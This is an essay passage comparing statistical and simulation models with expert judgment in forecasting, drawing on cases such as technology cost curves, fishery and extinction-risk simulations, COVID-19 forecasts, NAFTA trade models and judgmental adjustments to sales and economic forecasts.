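The first year of the pandemic was an unusual time to test extrapolation. Forecasts are usually less accurate for later months, but in the first tournament the average error (measured by MASE, where lower is better) was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six. Many series jumped early in the pandemic and later moved back towards their old levels, so forecasts that started from the latest values did worst for the nearest months.

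New data made the forecasts more accurate. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average error for November to April was 2.54 when they forecast those months in May and 1.99 when they did so in the autumn. Practice and feedback seem to have added little, since newcomers in November did just as well as teams that revised their earlier forecasts.

Bias against African Americans is the clearest example. Soon after the first tournament began, a police officer killed George Floyd and protests spread across the country. According to a reanalysis on R-bloggers, the measure of implicit bias then fell further than anyone had expected. The best of the original forecasts had a MASE of 4.55. Six months later, when the data included this fall, the best forecast had a MASE of 0.15. That forecast was a weighted average of the previous five months, adjusted using the other series.

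Most forecasts made without data did worse than those based on data, even in a year that should have suited verbal argument. A model fitted to quiet months contains no information about plagues, whereas psychologists have theories about how disease and isolation change people. The Collaborative chose its topics partly because such theories existed. R-bloggers singles out one impressive exception, a team called Erebuni, which foresaw a rise in support for Republicans that few others expected. The team argued from earlier research that threatening events make people more conservative, and that economic losses would push voters the same way. But about 34 teams forecast that series, so one may have succeeded by luck.

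### How an experience curve works

Forecasters extrapolate many kinds of data, including the abilities of AI systems, but the cost of technology has an especially long history of such models. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In symbols,

C = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

where x is the total made so far, C₀ is the cost when that total was x₀, and b measures how fast the cost falls. The drop per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate, and the resulting line is an experience curve or learning curve.

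Suppose a battery cost $100 when manufacturers had made 10,000 of them and $85 when they had made 20,000. The learning rate is 15%, and b is about 0.23. The curve predicts a cost of $85 × 0.85 = $72 at 40,000 batteries and $72 × 0.85 = $61 at 80,000. The calculation requires no knowledge of chemistry or factories. One number summarizes everything that made batteries cheaper, such as better designs and bigger plants, and the prediction assumes that the same mixture of causes will continue.

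To predict when batteries will cost $61, a forecaster also has to estimate when production will reach 80,000. The generalized version of Moore's law avoids this step by assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. If total production doubles every two years, a 15% drop per doubling equals a drop of about 8% per year, and the two laws give the same forecasts. The forecasts differ if production growth speeds up or stalls.

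*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws of this kind on 62 technologies by fitting each law to the early part of a technology's record and then predicting the later part. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

So experience curves have passed a test on outcomes that were not used to fit them, which few models of technological change can match. Still, a hindcast is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, as the sea ice forecasts showed. The sample may also favor technologies that became cheaper, because a product needs years of production to provide usable data, and products that stayed expensive may never have sold enough to do so.

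### Energy experts against cost curves

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compares such models with experts on the costs of energy technologies. The experts' forecasts came from elicitation studies, in which researchers formally ask specialists for their best estimate of a future cost and a range around it. Meng and colleagues produced model forecasts from various past years and compared both kinds of forecast with the costs observed in 2019. Both expert forecasts and observed costs were available for six technologies, including solar power and onshore wind.

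The study used four models, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre linked to the study. Some models predicted cost from total installed capacity, as Wright's law does, and others from time alone, as Moore's law does. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead.

The models were more accurate overall. Their central forecasts were closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies, and their 90% ranges (5th to 95th percentile) contained the real cost much more often than the experts' did. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030 across ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. If these experts know no more about the future than the earlier ones did, their ranges are probably too narrow as well.

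The models and the experts all underestimated progress for almost every technology, so actual costs in 2019 were lower than forecast. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that policies, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector in ways the past data didn't reflect.

Six technologies are a small sample, and they are not independent. If the same policies made both wind and solar power cheaper, a forecast that missed this for one would probably miss it for the other. Hindsight may also have favoured the models, because the researchers ran them after the 2019 costs were known, whereas the experts answered before. The laws behind the models are decades old, which limited the researchers' freedom to pick whatever fit the results, but they still had to choose which versions to run and on which data.

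Like most of the research, the study compares models alone with experts alone, so it doesn't show what the experts would have predicted if they had been given an experience curve. Some may already have been thinking of one when they answered.

### What happens when the trend breaks

An experience curve can be accurate for decades and then fail quickly, because even small differences in the learning rate compound. For example, a battery's learning rate might jump from 15% to 40% once manufacturers have made 20,000 units.

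| Batteries made | Forecast at 15% | Cost if the rate jumps to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $85 | $85 |
| 40,000 | $72 | $51 |
| 80,000 | $61 | $31 |
| 160,000 | $52 | $18 |

After three more doublings, the forecast is almost three times the real cost. A range around the forecast may not help, because a trend model usually bases its range on how much past costs differed from the trend. If the past contains no break of this size, the range will be too narrow to include one.

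Something similar happened with wind power. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35% to 46% over roughly the five years to 2020, two to four times the long-term rate. Cost forecasts from an experience curve fitted to the long-term record would have been much too high.

The experts did no better at foreseeing this. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports a 2015 survey of 163 leading specialists, whose median scenario had costs falling by 24% to 30% by 2030. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 (*Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*). By then costs had fallen far more than the first survey had predicted, and the costs that experts predicted for 2050 in the second survey were about half those in the first.

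Unlike a trend model, verbal argument can allow for a cause that isn't in the data yet. The wind experts presumably knew about subsidies, larger turbines and growing competition, but still underestimated the change. The forecasters who predicted that German COVID-19 cases would turn after a lockdown did better, but they were looking only a few weeks ahead, and the government had already announced the lockdown. Experts forecasting a decade ahead have to judge whether a trend will break, when, and how far the new trend will depart from the old one.

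The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts have routinely underestimated how fast renewable energy would become cheaper, despite evidence that its costs follow Wright's law. Gambhir had compared a variety of 2014 forecasts of offshore wind costs with actual costs, which fell faster than in any of the forecasts.

Trends can also break in the other direction, as when solar panel prices rose in 2021 because polysilicon, their main raw material, became more expensive. Gambhir and colleagues (2021) describe several reasons a learning curve might stop working: a material can run short, a technology can approach a physical limit on its performance, or it can mature until few easy improvements remain. They suggest that forecasters combine cost projections with research on how innovations develop and spread. This could warn of a coming break, but it relies on the verbal judgments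 that the curve was supposed to replace.

### Later work on cost curves

Some quantitative models have done badly at this task too. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) points out that most energy-economy models have overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. Its own forecasts for solar power, wind, batteries and hydrogen electrolysers use methods that had passed forecasting tests on past data from more than 50 technologies.

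According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), energy models depend heavily on the cost projections people put into them, and many of those projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. A large model can therefore give wrong answers simply because someone entered a cautious guess.

*The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that, for electrolysers, several defensible versions of the experience curve give materially different cost forecasts at the same learning rate. One reason is that forecasters have to decide which production to count. Suppose the world has built 20 gigawatts of an old design and 1 gigawatt of a new one, and will now build another 7 gigawatts of the new design. If the new design gets cheaper only through its own production, the relevant total goes from 1 to 8 gigawatts, which is three doublings. At a learning rate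 of 15%, its cost falls by 39%. If production of either design makes both cheaper, the total goes from 21 to 28 gigawatts, which is less than half a doubling, and the cost falls by only 7%.

Past cost data may not show which version of the model is right, especially for a new technology. Uncertainty about the model's structure can then exceed the range of forecasts from any single version. The paper recommends comparing forecasts from several structures instead of relying on one by default.

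A new technology may not have been produced enough to estimate its learning rate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a solution that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much each installation needed customizing, rather than to predict its cost, which experts have done poorly. Because these features are related to learning rates in past technologies, the ratings can be turned into a range of likely rates for use in an experience curve.

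In this method, experts judge the features and a formula combines them, as Dawes recommended for hospitals and universities. Sievert and colleagues checked the method against the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat. The projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the check covered only three technologies whose costs were already known, and a range can overlap with actual costs partly because it is wide.

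## Simulating how a system works

A simulation model starts from assumptions about how a system works, such as how fast fish breed or how often infected people infect others, and computes the consequences step by step. Its user can change one of the assumed causes and calculate an outcome that has never happened. An experience curve contains no causes, so forecasters can't use it to predict the effect of a new one.

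Take the rule for a stock of herring in Holden and Ellner (2016), *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources*. In an average year,

next year's stock = 2.1 × S / (1 + 0.000204 × S)

where S is the number of tons of fish that the fleet leaves in the sea. If nobody fishes, the stock settles at about 5,400 tons. If the fleet always leaves 4,000 tons, they grow to about 4,630 by the next year, so it can catch 630 tons a year indefinitely. Leaving 2,000 tons allows a yearly catch of about 980 tons, but leaving only 500 allows just 450.

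Suppose the fleet has always left about 4,000 tons of fish uncaught. The record of past catches is then flat, and the manager can't predict the effects of heavier fishing by extending it. The simulation predicts that catches could rise by more than half before overfishing reduces them. But this prediction is right only if the stock grows as simulated at sizes nobody has observed.

### Extinction risk in invented species

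Conservation agencies estimate the risk that a species will die out with population models or by asking experts. Checking the estimates is hard because an extinction happens only once and may take decades. *Comparing predictions of extinction risk using models and subjective judgement* (McCarthy, Keith and colleagues, 2004) avoided this problem by inventing nine species.

The researchers wrote a detailed computer model of each species and kept it secret. The frog's numbers, for example, depended on rainfall, age, competition for chances to breed, and inbreeding. Each model produced ten years of population data, which the researchers then made as patchy as real field data (the simulated snail survey detected only about 10% of the snails). In an online competition, they invited anyone to use these data to predict how likely each species was to decline or die out over the next 10 and 50 years.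 Entrants also had to predict how the risks would change if the species had 20% fewer offspring, or if its habitat could support 20% more animals or plants. The researchers ran the secret models 1,000 times to get the true risks.

Five of the species came with data on where they lived, but they attracted only six entries, one of which relied on judgment. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the other four: a frog, a snail, a small mammal and a small plant. For these, McCarthy and colleagues compared nine entries that used models with ten that used subjective judgment. The ecologists who relied on judgment also knew quantitative methods, and everyone had the same information. This therefore comes unusually close to comparing experts with and without a model, although the entrants chose their own methods.

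| | Models | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all predictions of risk | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Average error over 10 years | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Average error over 50 years | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Average error in predicted changes in risk | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Average bias | +0.04 | +0.20 |

An error of 0.23 is like predicting a 50% risk when the true risk is 27%. Four of the five most accurate entries used models, but a result like that would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The models' small advantage was mostly in the ten-year predictions and had almost disappeared by 50 years.

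The difference in bias is clearer. The five least biased entries all used models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The ecologists who relied on judgment overestimated the risks by 0.20 on average, and the modellers by only 0.04. (The modellers' figure is flattering, because their risks were too high for the snail and too low for the plant, and these errors partly cancel.)

A shared bias is worse than random error of the same size, because averaging several experts doesn't remove it. For the frog, the ecologists' average error and average bias were both 0.31, so almost all their errors were in the same direction, and asking ten more ecologists would have helped very little.

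McCarthy and colleagues left three model entries out of the main comparison and analysed them separately. Two used a mathematical shortcut that the researchers expected, from earlier research, to work badly for these species. The third came from an inexperienced modeller whose risk estimates were unreasonably high given the data. All three did poorly, so including them would have made the models' lead in accuracy even smaller. An agency that didn't know the earlier research could easily have chosen the shortcut, so testing was useful here for showing which models to avoid.

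The correct answers in this competition came from a simulation, which may have helped the modellers. McCarthy and colleagues reply that the secret models were too detailed for anyone to reproduce by chance, and that every entrant's model was much simpler. I am more worried that the invented species never faced threats such as a new disease or a new road through their habitat.

When the plant had fewer offspring, inbreeding made its decline much worse than the entrants expected. On average, the modellers underestimated changes in the plant's risk by 0.26, and the other ecologists underestimated them by 0.34. Modellers can simulate conditions that nobody has seen, but the simulation will give the wrong answer if they leave out a cause that matters under those conditions.

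The modellers also needed more time, one or two days compared with an hour or two for most of the ecologists who used judgment. McCarthy and colleagues concede that judgment may be more efficient for this reason, but they still prefer models, partly because other people can inspect and criticize a model's assumptions.

### Students and models manage a fishery

A fishery manager can learn from each year's results and change strategy, which might compensate for having no model. Holden and Ellner tested this with an online game. Students in two college courses and at a graduate colloquium managed a simulated herring fishery for 21 turns, after eight practice turns. On each turn they saw their past catches and an estimate of the stock, then decided how much to catch. The game recorded each student's random good and bad years so that a model could later play under the same conditions.

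The model used the student's practice game to estimate how the stock grew, calculated the best catch as if that estimate were right, and updated the estimate after every turn. On average, the students earned 65% of what a manager who knew the true growth rule would have earned. Most of them did worse than the models, including models that used the wrong equation for growth.

A second game involved salmon, which take three years to mature. The most profitable strategy is to catch only adults and leave the younger fish to grow. The students earned 64% of the optimum, and a model with the correct life cycle earned 98%. A model that treated salmon of all ages as one stock still earned 72% and beat 66% of the 172 players.

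These players were not experts. In the herring game, only two reported any experience managing fisheries, and the only stake was a place on a leaderboard. The game also measured profits, which depend on decisions as well as predictions. Mathematicians had already worked out that the best policy for such a stock is to leave a fixed amount of fish in the sea each year, and the models followed this policy automatically. Only 30 of the 198 herring players used a strategy closer to this policy than to catching a fixed amount or a fixed share of the stock.

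So some of the models' advantage probably came from how they turned predictions into decisions, since their estimates of the stock's growth were often poor. In over 40% of herring games, the estimate of one of the two numbers in the growth rule was still off by more than 25% after all 21 turns.

The model that omitted age also had the worst failures. In its worst games, it left so few salmon that the fishery collapsed, and it earned less than the least successful student. The herring model's poor results were also usually due to overfishing. This tended to happen when conditions varied a lot from year to year and the student had left about the same amount of fish on every practice turn. Those turns show growth from only one stock size, and many different growth curves can pass through that point.

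Holden and Ellner think real fisheries often have this problem, because many stocks have been overfished for as long as anyone has recorded them. A model of such a stock could predict every year on record accurately and still be wrong about how the stock would recover if fishing stopped. The models in the game updated their numbers on every turn, but they included no test for whether the equation was the wrong kind.

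### COVID-19 cases and deaths

Epidemic forecasts are easier to check because the outcome is known within weeks. During the pandemic, forecasting hubs collected predictions from many research teams every week. Bosse and colleagues submitted their human forecasters' combined predictions to the hub for Germany and Poland for 21 weeks, then compared them with the median prediction of the hub's other models (about five on average).

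The table shows weighted interval scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, relative to the hub's combined models (below 1 is better).

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Hub's other models, combined | 1 | 1 |
| Model that continues the latest growth rate | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that calculates deaths from earlier cases | – | 1.22 |

The crowd predicted cases better than the combined models did, but predicted deaths worse. This is probably because deaths follow cases after a delay, so much of the information needed to predict them is already available.

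Suppose 2% of reported cases end in death, half of them two weeks after the report and half three weeks after. A country reported 100,000 cases last week and 140,000 this week. We should expect 0.02 × (0.5 × 140,000 + 0.5 × 100,000) = 2,400 deaths two weeks from now. A lockdown announced tomorrow would hardly change this number, because the people it counts have already tested positive. But a lockdown could greatly change the number of new cases, so following the news helps predict those.

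Results from the two models that Bosse and colleagues built support this explanation. One model continued the latest growth rate, predicting deaths only from past deaths, and did much worse than the crowd. The other calculated deaths from earlier cases, as in the example. It did slightly better than the crowd one and two weeks ahead, but worse at three and four weeks. By then, many of the deaths would come from cases that had not yet been reported, so the model had to rely on forecasts of cases.

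Bosse and colleagues suggest that people struggle to judge the exact relationship between cases and deaths in their heads. The crowd consistently predicted too many deaths. But the comparison for deaths started only in mid-December, and each prediction typically had six forecasters, so the gap could differ in another crowd or wave.

American evidence from the following months doesn't show the same pattern. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) compared a combined human forecast with a combination of up to 48 computer models. The human forecasts came from six monthly surveys on two public forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. For weekly cases, the average error was 33.5% for the humans and 32.8% for the models. For deaths, it was 7% for the humans and 10% for the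 models. The humans were closer to the truth in three of the six predictions of cases and four of the six of deaths.

Codi and colleagues suggest that people may be able to learn how cases and deaths are related after all. That could be true, but six predictions of each quantity are far too few to show it.

*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same surveys with the weighted interval score and also found that the human and model ensembles performed about equally well. Individual people did slightly worse than individual models, so people seem to have gained more from being averaged. Combining people and models improved predictions of cases over models alone, but not predictions of deaths.

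Even the improvement for cases is uncertain. Many forecasters skipped some surveys, and the researchers tried several ways of filling in the missing forecasts. The improvement was statistically significant with the most successful of these methods. When they used only forecasters who had answered everything and weighted them equally, the improvement was less than half as large and was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). McAndrew and colleagues describe the work as a source of hypotheses.

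An earlier study suggests that people forecast better than models in familiar situations and slightly worse in new ones. According to Bosse and colleagues, Farrow and colleagues found that people could beat computer models at predicting two American flu seasons, for which there was plenty of past data. People did slightly worse than the models at predicting an outbreak of chikungunya, a viral disease that was largely new to the Americas.

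Regular checking of COVID-19 forecasts showed how far ahead the models were useful, though it did not make them better than people at everything. Earlier results had shown that forecasts of cases were poor beyond two weeks, so Bosse and colleagues concentrated on forecasts two weeks ahead. With such a record, a health ministry could use a model's forecast to plan hospital beds for the next two weeks but distrust its forecast for the next month.

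### Trade models and NAFTA

In the early 1990s, policymakers wanted to know how the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) would affect industries in the United States, Canada and Mexico. To find out, economists used applied general equilibrium models, which simulate whole economies, including households, governments, and industries that buy from one another. The modeller chooses parameters that make the model reproduce the economy in a base year, then lowers the tariffs and calculates the new pattern of trade.

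The models had not been confirmed for this use. NAFTA came into force in 1994, and the evaluations of its predicted effects cited in *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) date from 1999 or later. One of them, *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003), found that three of the most prominent models had "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade and had failed to predict much of the difference between industries.

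Kehoe's keynote address, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, gives details of a model by economist Horacio Sobarzo. The figures below show how much Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada grew between 1989 and 2009, relative to the size of Mexico's economy.

| Industry | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | −2.7% | 218.5% |
| Textiles | −1.2% | 131.3% |
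| Food | −5.0% | 128.8% |
| Nonelectrical machinery | 20.7% | 115.8% |
| Metal products | 9.5% | 94.8% |
| Wood | 11.7% | 2.9% |

Across all 21 industries, the correlation between predicted and actual growth was −0.12, so the predictions were about as good as random guesses at identifying which industries would grow most.

Kehoe attributes part of the failure to the models' assumption that cutting a tariff increases trade in proportion to existing trade. Suppose a 1% fall in price raises imports by about 5%, and removing a tariff makes imported goods 10% cheaper. Ignoring knock-on effects, imports then rise by a factor of (1 / 0.9)⁵, or about 1.7. In the model, Mexico's imports of a product would rise from 100 tons to about 170, but imports of a product it didn't already import would stay at zero.

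In reality, after trade agreements, trade usually grew most in the products that countries had traded least, which together made up the bottom tenth of their trade. For Canada's exports to Mexico, this bottom tenth contained more than 1,300 products, while the top tenth contained six. Kehoe and colleagues turned this pattern into a very simple rule, which predicts that an industry's trade will grow more if little-traded products make up more of it. For the same Mexican imports, the rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with actual growth.

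The rule had the benefit of hindsight, because economists noticed the pattern after NAFTA, so Kehoe and colleagues also tested it on four later agreements, including those between the United States and Australia and between China and New Zealand. They compared the rule with a standard version of the Global Trade Analysis Project model, which governments and international organizations widely use. Each agreement gave two tests, one for exports in each direction. The correlation between the model's predictions and actual growth ranged from −0.36 to 0.27 and averaged zero. The rule's correlation averaged 0.49 and was higher than the model's in all eight tests.

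This was still a test on past data, and Kehoe and colleagues excluded two industries as outliers, American petroleum exports to Chile and Australian beef exports to the United States. They also point out that the countries signed other agreements in the same period, which the model's predictions did not account for. For NAFTA, though, including the actual changes in other countries' tariffs improved the models' accuracy only slightly.

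These studies show that a detailed model can be less accurate than a rule with a single input, even when experts built the model and governments rely on it. They can't show that verbal argument would have been more accurate, because no economists in them were asked to predict the effects of trade agreements without a model. Checking the models' predictions helped economists find the faulty assumption, which is hard to do when a forecast comes from someone's general impression.

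The same type of model has done well on another question. In 1986 Spain joined the European Community and replaced a range of indirect taxes with a value-added tax. Kehoe and others had simulated the effects of the reform. According to Kehoe's slides, *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (2014), the simulated changes in five items of the public finances had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual changes. For consumer prices, the correlation was −0.08 when the model included only the reform and 0.94 when the researchers added the other economic shocks of that year. The Spanish government could therefore have used the model to predict how the reform would affect its revenue, but predicting prices well also required knowing about the other shocks.

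## Correcting a model's output by judgment

The simulation of Spain's tax reform predicted consumer prices well only after economists added the year's other shocks. People who use a model often know about such a shock before the model includes it, and they can correct the forecast by hand.

Meehl uses a broken leg as an example of a good reason to correct a model's output. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody should stick with 90%. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to have an input for them, but anyone can tell that one makes the trip unlikely. The German lockdown of November 2020 was the same kind of reason to correct the epidemic model that had no input for it.

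This override is safe because the fact is certain, its effect is obvious, and the 90% estimate doesn't already reflect it. Most reasons for overriding a model are weaker. If a colleague thinks the professor looked tired at lunch, the colleague may be mistaken, and tired professors may go to the cinema anyway. The formula's 10% chance of a night at home also includes the nights when the professor was tired.

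### Overrides that are usually right

For a yes-or-no prediction, an override reverses the model's forecast, so overrides improve accuracy if more than half of them are right. For a quantity, the size of the correction also matters. Suppose a model of a bakery's daily sales is always off by 20 loaves, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The baker corrects it every day and picks the right direction 60% of the time.

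| Size of correction | Error if direction is right | Error if direction is wrong | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 |
| 10 loaves | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| 20 loaves | 0 | 40 | 16 |
| 30 loaves | 10 | 50 | 26 |

With corrections of 30 loaves, the baker improves the forecast on 60% of days but raises the average error from 20 to 26. A correction in the right direction can remove at most 20 loaves of error, but a correction in the wrong direction adds its full size. Corrections reduce the average error only if they are smaller than 24 loaves. If we square the errors, which penalizes large misses more heavily, the limit drops to 8 loaves.

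*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments in which people often adjusted statistical forecasts without any extra information, perhaps because they saw patterns in random noise. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept doing this even though a screen showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Corrections were likely to help when people had reliable information about an event that the forecast had missed, such as a coming sales promotion, and noise didn't hide the event's effect.

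### Sales forecasts in four companies

Many companies use software to forecast the sales of each product. Staff from departments such as marketing and production then meet to adjust the forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the staff were too optimistic.

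The success of large adjustments is consistent with the bakery example, because the baker is right 60% of the time whatever the size of the correction, whereas company staff probably make big changes mainly when they have good information. The 2006 paper's data on three manufacturers and a retailer support this. The manufacturers' small upward adjustments were in the right direction 55% of the time and their large ones 74%. For the retailer, the figures were 36% and 61%. Downward adjustments were in the right direction more often, ranging from 63% for the manufacturers' small ones to 82% for the retailer's large ones.

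The paper also shows how adjustments changed the error, as a percentage of actual sales (the means leave out extreme values).

| Adjustments | Median error before | Median error after | Mean error before | Mean error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
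| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but increased the mean error, so a minority of them must have made the forecasts much less accurate. The retailer's upward adjustments doubled both the median and the mean error. These adjustments had a median size of 33% of the software's forecast, but the software's median error on those products was only 21% of sales, so even an adjustment in the right direction would often have overshot.

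Percentage errors make upward adjustments look somewhat worse than they are, because a forecast can exceed actual sales by any percentage but can fall short by at most 100%. But this can't explain why about half of the retailer's upward adjustments went in the wrong direction.

The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, far too many for every adjustment to have been a response to a rare event. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, also conclude from a study of four large companies that staff adjust too much. Some staff may have distrusted the software. At the retailer they had reason to, because the software's forecasts were less accurate than assuming the same sales as the week before. The retailer's downward adjustments improved the software's forecasts, but the adjusted forecasts still had a median error of 20.9%, compared with 14.7%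 for the "no change" rule.

### Economists and their models

The European Central Bank (ECB) regularly surveys professional forecasters about the euro-area economy, and every five years it also asks how they produce their forecasts. The first of these special surveys, in 2008, received 45 replies. On average, the forecasters attributed 40% of their forecasts to judgment and the rest mainly to models (Meyler and Rubene, 2009, *Results of a special questionnaire for participants in the ECB Survey*). For inflation, the share attributed to judgment rose from about 37% for forecasts up to a year ahead to 54% for those five years ahead. In the 2018 survey, only about 10% of respondents said judgment played no role in their central forecasts.

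In the latest special survey, which 41 institutions answered in late 2023, about 30% of forecasts up to a year ahead came essentially from judgment, compared with about 60% of those four to five years ahead (ECB, 2024). Most of the others came from models whose output the forecasters had adjusted. More than 75% of the probabilities they gave for different ranges of inflation, growth and unemployment also came essentially from judgment. Only two respondents routinely checked how accurate their probabilities had been, so most would have had trouble noticing any overconfidence.

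Testing whether this judgment helps requires forecasts from the same model with and without it. Four prominent American forecasters gave both to McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who published the results in 1990. For 841 forecasts one quarter ahead, the adjustments improved accuracy a little over 60% of the time. They moved the forecast in the wrong direction in 26% of cases, and in another 11% they moved it in the right direction but so far that it became less accurate.

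These adjustments also reduced the overall error, unlike the baker's largest corrections. McNees calculated the root mean squared error for 71 combinations of a forecaster and an economic variable, and the adjusted forecasts had the smaller error in 54.

Much of the benefit may have come from newer data. The forecasters improved 90% of their models' forecasts of short-term interest rates, for which the models used quarterly data but the forecasters could look up current rates. Adjustments improved only 36% of forecasts for imports, which had few reliable current figures, and 55% of forecasts for overall economic growth, little better than chance. An economist who corrects a model using last month's interest rates is exercising judgment, but a model that accepted monthly data could use the same information.

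The forecasters also tended to adjust too much. For each forecaster and variable, McNees calculated what share of the usual adjustment would have given the most accurate forecasts. One quarter ahead, that share was below 100% in 32 cases and above it in 13, counting only differences that met a 50% confidence level. That level is lenient, but McNees reports that the imbalance is even greater at 90%.

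Adjustments improved 57% of forecasts a year ahead and 58% of those two years ahead. These figures are less reliable because the data covered only three years and the forecast periods overlapped. For two of the four forecasters, adjustments to these longer forecasts did harm about as often as they helped, or more often. The ECB's respondents rely most on judgment for forecasts five years ahead. These results offer little support for that practice, although the respondents' models may also be poor at that range.

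### Does technique predict accuracy?

If models make economists more accurate, those who rely on them more should have better records. Batchelor and Dua tested this in *Forecaster Ideology, Forecasting Technique, and the Accuracy of Economic Forecasts* (1990), but later researchers describe their findings differently. Döpke, Fritsche and Waldhof, in *Theories, techniques and the formation of German business cycle forecasts* (2017), write that neither economic theory nor technique had a strong effect on accuracy. *Forecasters and Rationality*, a commentary on research into forecasters' behaviour, cites Batchelor and Dua as evidence that both partly explain accuracy. The two descriptions are compatible if the effects were small.

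Batchelor and Dua (1991), in *Blue Chip Rationality Tests*, tested whether forecasters were "rational", which in this literature means that they made full use of the information they had. Forecasters were more likely to pass if they relied on a mainstream economic theory and also used substantial judgment. This fits McNees's evidence that a model's forecasts are usually more accurate with adjustments than without them.

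Later studies haven't shown any approach to be clearly more accurate either. According to Döpke and colleagues, Ashiya (2006) found no link between technique and accuracy among Japanese forecasters. Their own survey of 82 people who forecast the German economy found no stable link, but the test was weak because they compared rankings by eye, grouping institutions by economic theory and by whether they were public or private, and only four institutions leaned towards neoclassical economics. In a later analysis, *Never Change a Losing Horse?* (2020), Döpke, Fritsche and Waldhof found that forecasters who were more open to new methods tended to have worse records. The estimate was imprecise, and a bad record may lead people to look for new methods.

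Economists may differ too little in accuracy for any effect of technique to show. *All Forecasters Are Equal* (Batchelor, 1990) reanalysed the records of American forecasters and found that their rankings differed no more than chance would produce if all were equally good. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2021) found lasting differences among forecasters surveyed by the ECB, but some were relatively accurate in calm periods and others in volatile ones. A ranking over many years could therefore hide real differences in skill.

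Most economists combine models with judgment, and many of the German forecasters preferred to stay close to the consensus. Two economists who describe their methods differently may therefore publish nearly the same forecast, and knowing that one relies more on models would be little help in choosing between them.

### Better models leave less to correct

McNees points out that adjustments to a model's forecast help most when the forecaster is unusually astute or the model is unusually poor. Weather forecasting is a convenient example because forecasters can check their corrections the next day.

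Suppose a model's temperature forecasts have a typical error of 4 degrees, with no tendency to be too high or too low. Each day a forecaster estimates the model's error from local conditions and corrects the forecast by the full estimate. These estimates are typically off by 3 degrees, so the correction reduces the forecast's typical error from 4 degrees to 3. If a new model has a typical error of 2 degrees and the forecaster's estimates are no better than before, correcting in the same way increases the error from 2 degrees to 3.

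The forecaster would do better to apply only part of each correction. If M is the model's typical error, F is the typical error of the forecaster's estimates, and the two errors are unrelated, the best share to apply is

M² / (M² + F²)

and the remaining error is M × F / √(M² + F²).

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the model alone | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Error after the full correction | 3.0 | 3.0 |
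| Best share of the correction | 64% | 31% |
| Error after the best share | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Even a forecaster who always applies the best share gains 1.6 degrees with the old model but only 0.3 with the new one. The estimates might also get worse, because a better model may already include the local conditions that the forecaster used to correct for. A rare fact that the model lacks can still justify a large correction, but the new model will lack fewer of them.

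To find the best share, forecasters have to record both the model's output and their own final forecast. In a year, a weather forecaster can compare hundreds of these pairs with the actual temperatures and notice when a new model needs smaller corrections. An economist who forecasts growth five years ahead completes only a handful of non-overlapping forecasts in a career, and the model will probably change several times in that period.

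## Structured elicitation and predictions of study results

Sometimes experts have no model to correct. For example, researchers asked 11 experts whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie. But experts' unaided numerical estimates are often poor, as they were in the forecasts of energy costs. Structured elicitation is meant to improve these estimates by using a formal procedure to obtain probabilities or ranges from experts and combine them.

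### Cooke's classical model

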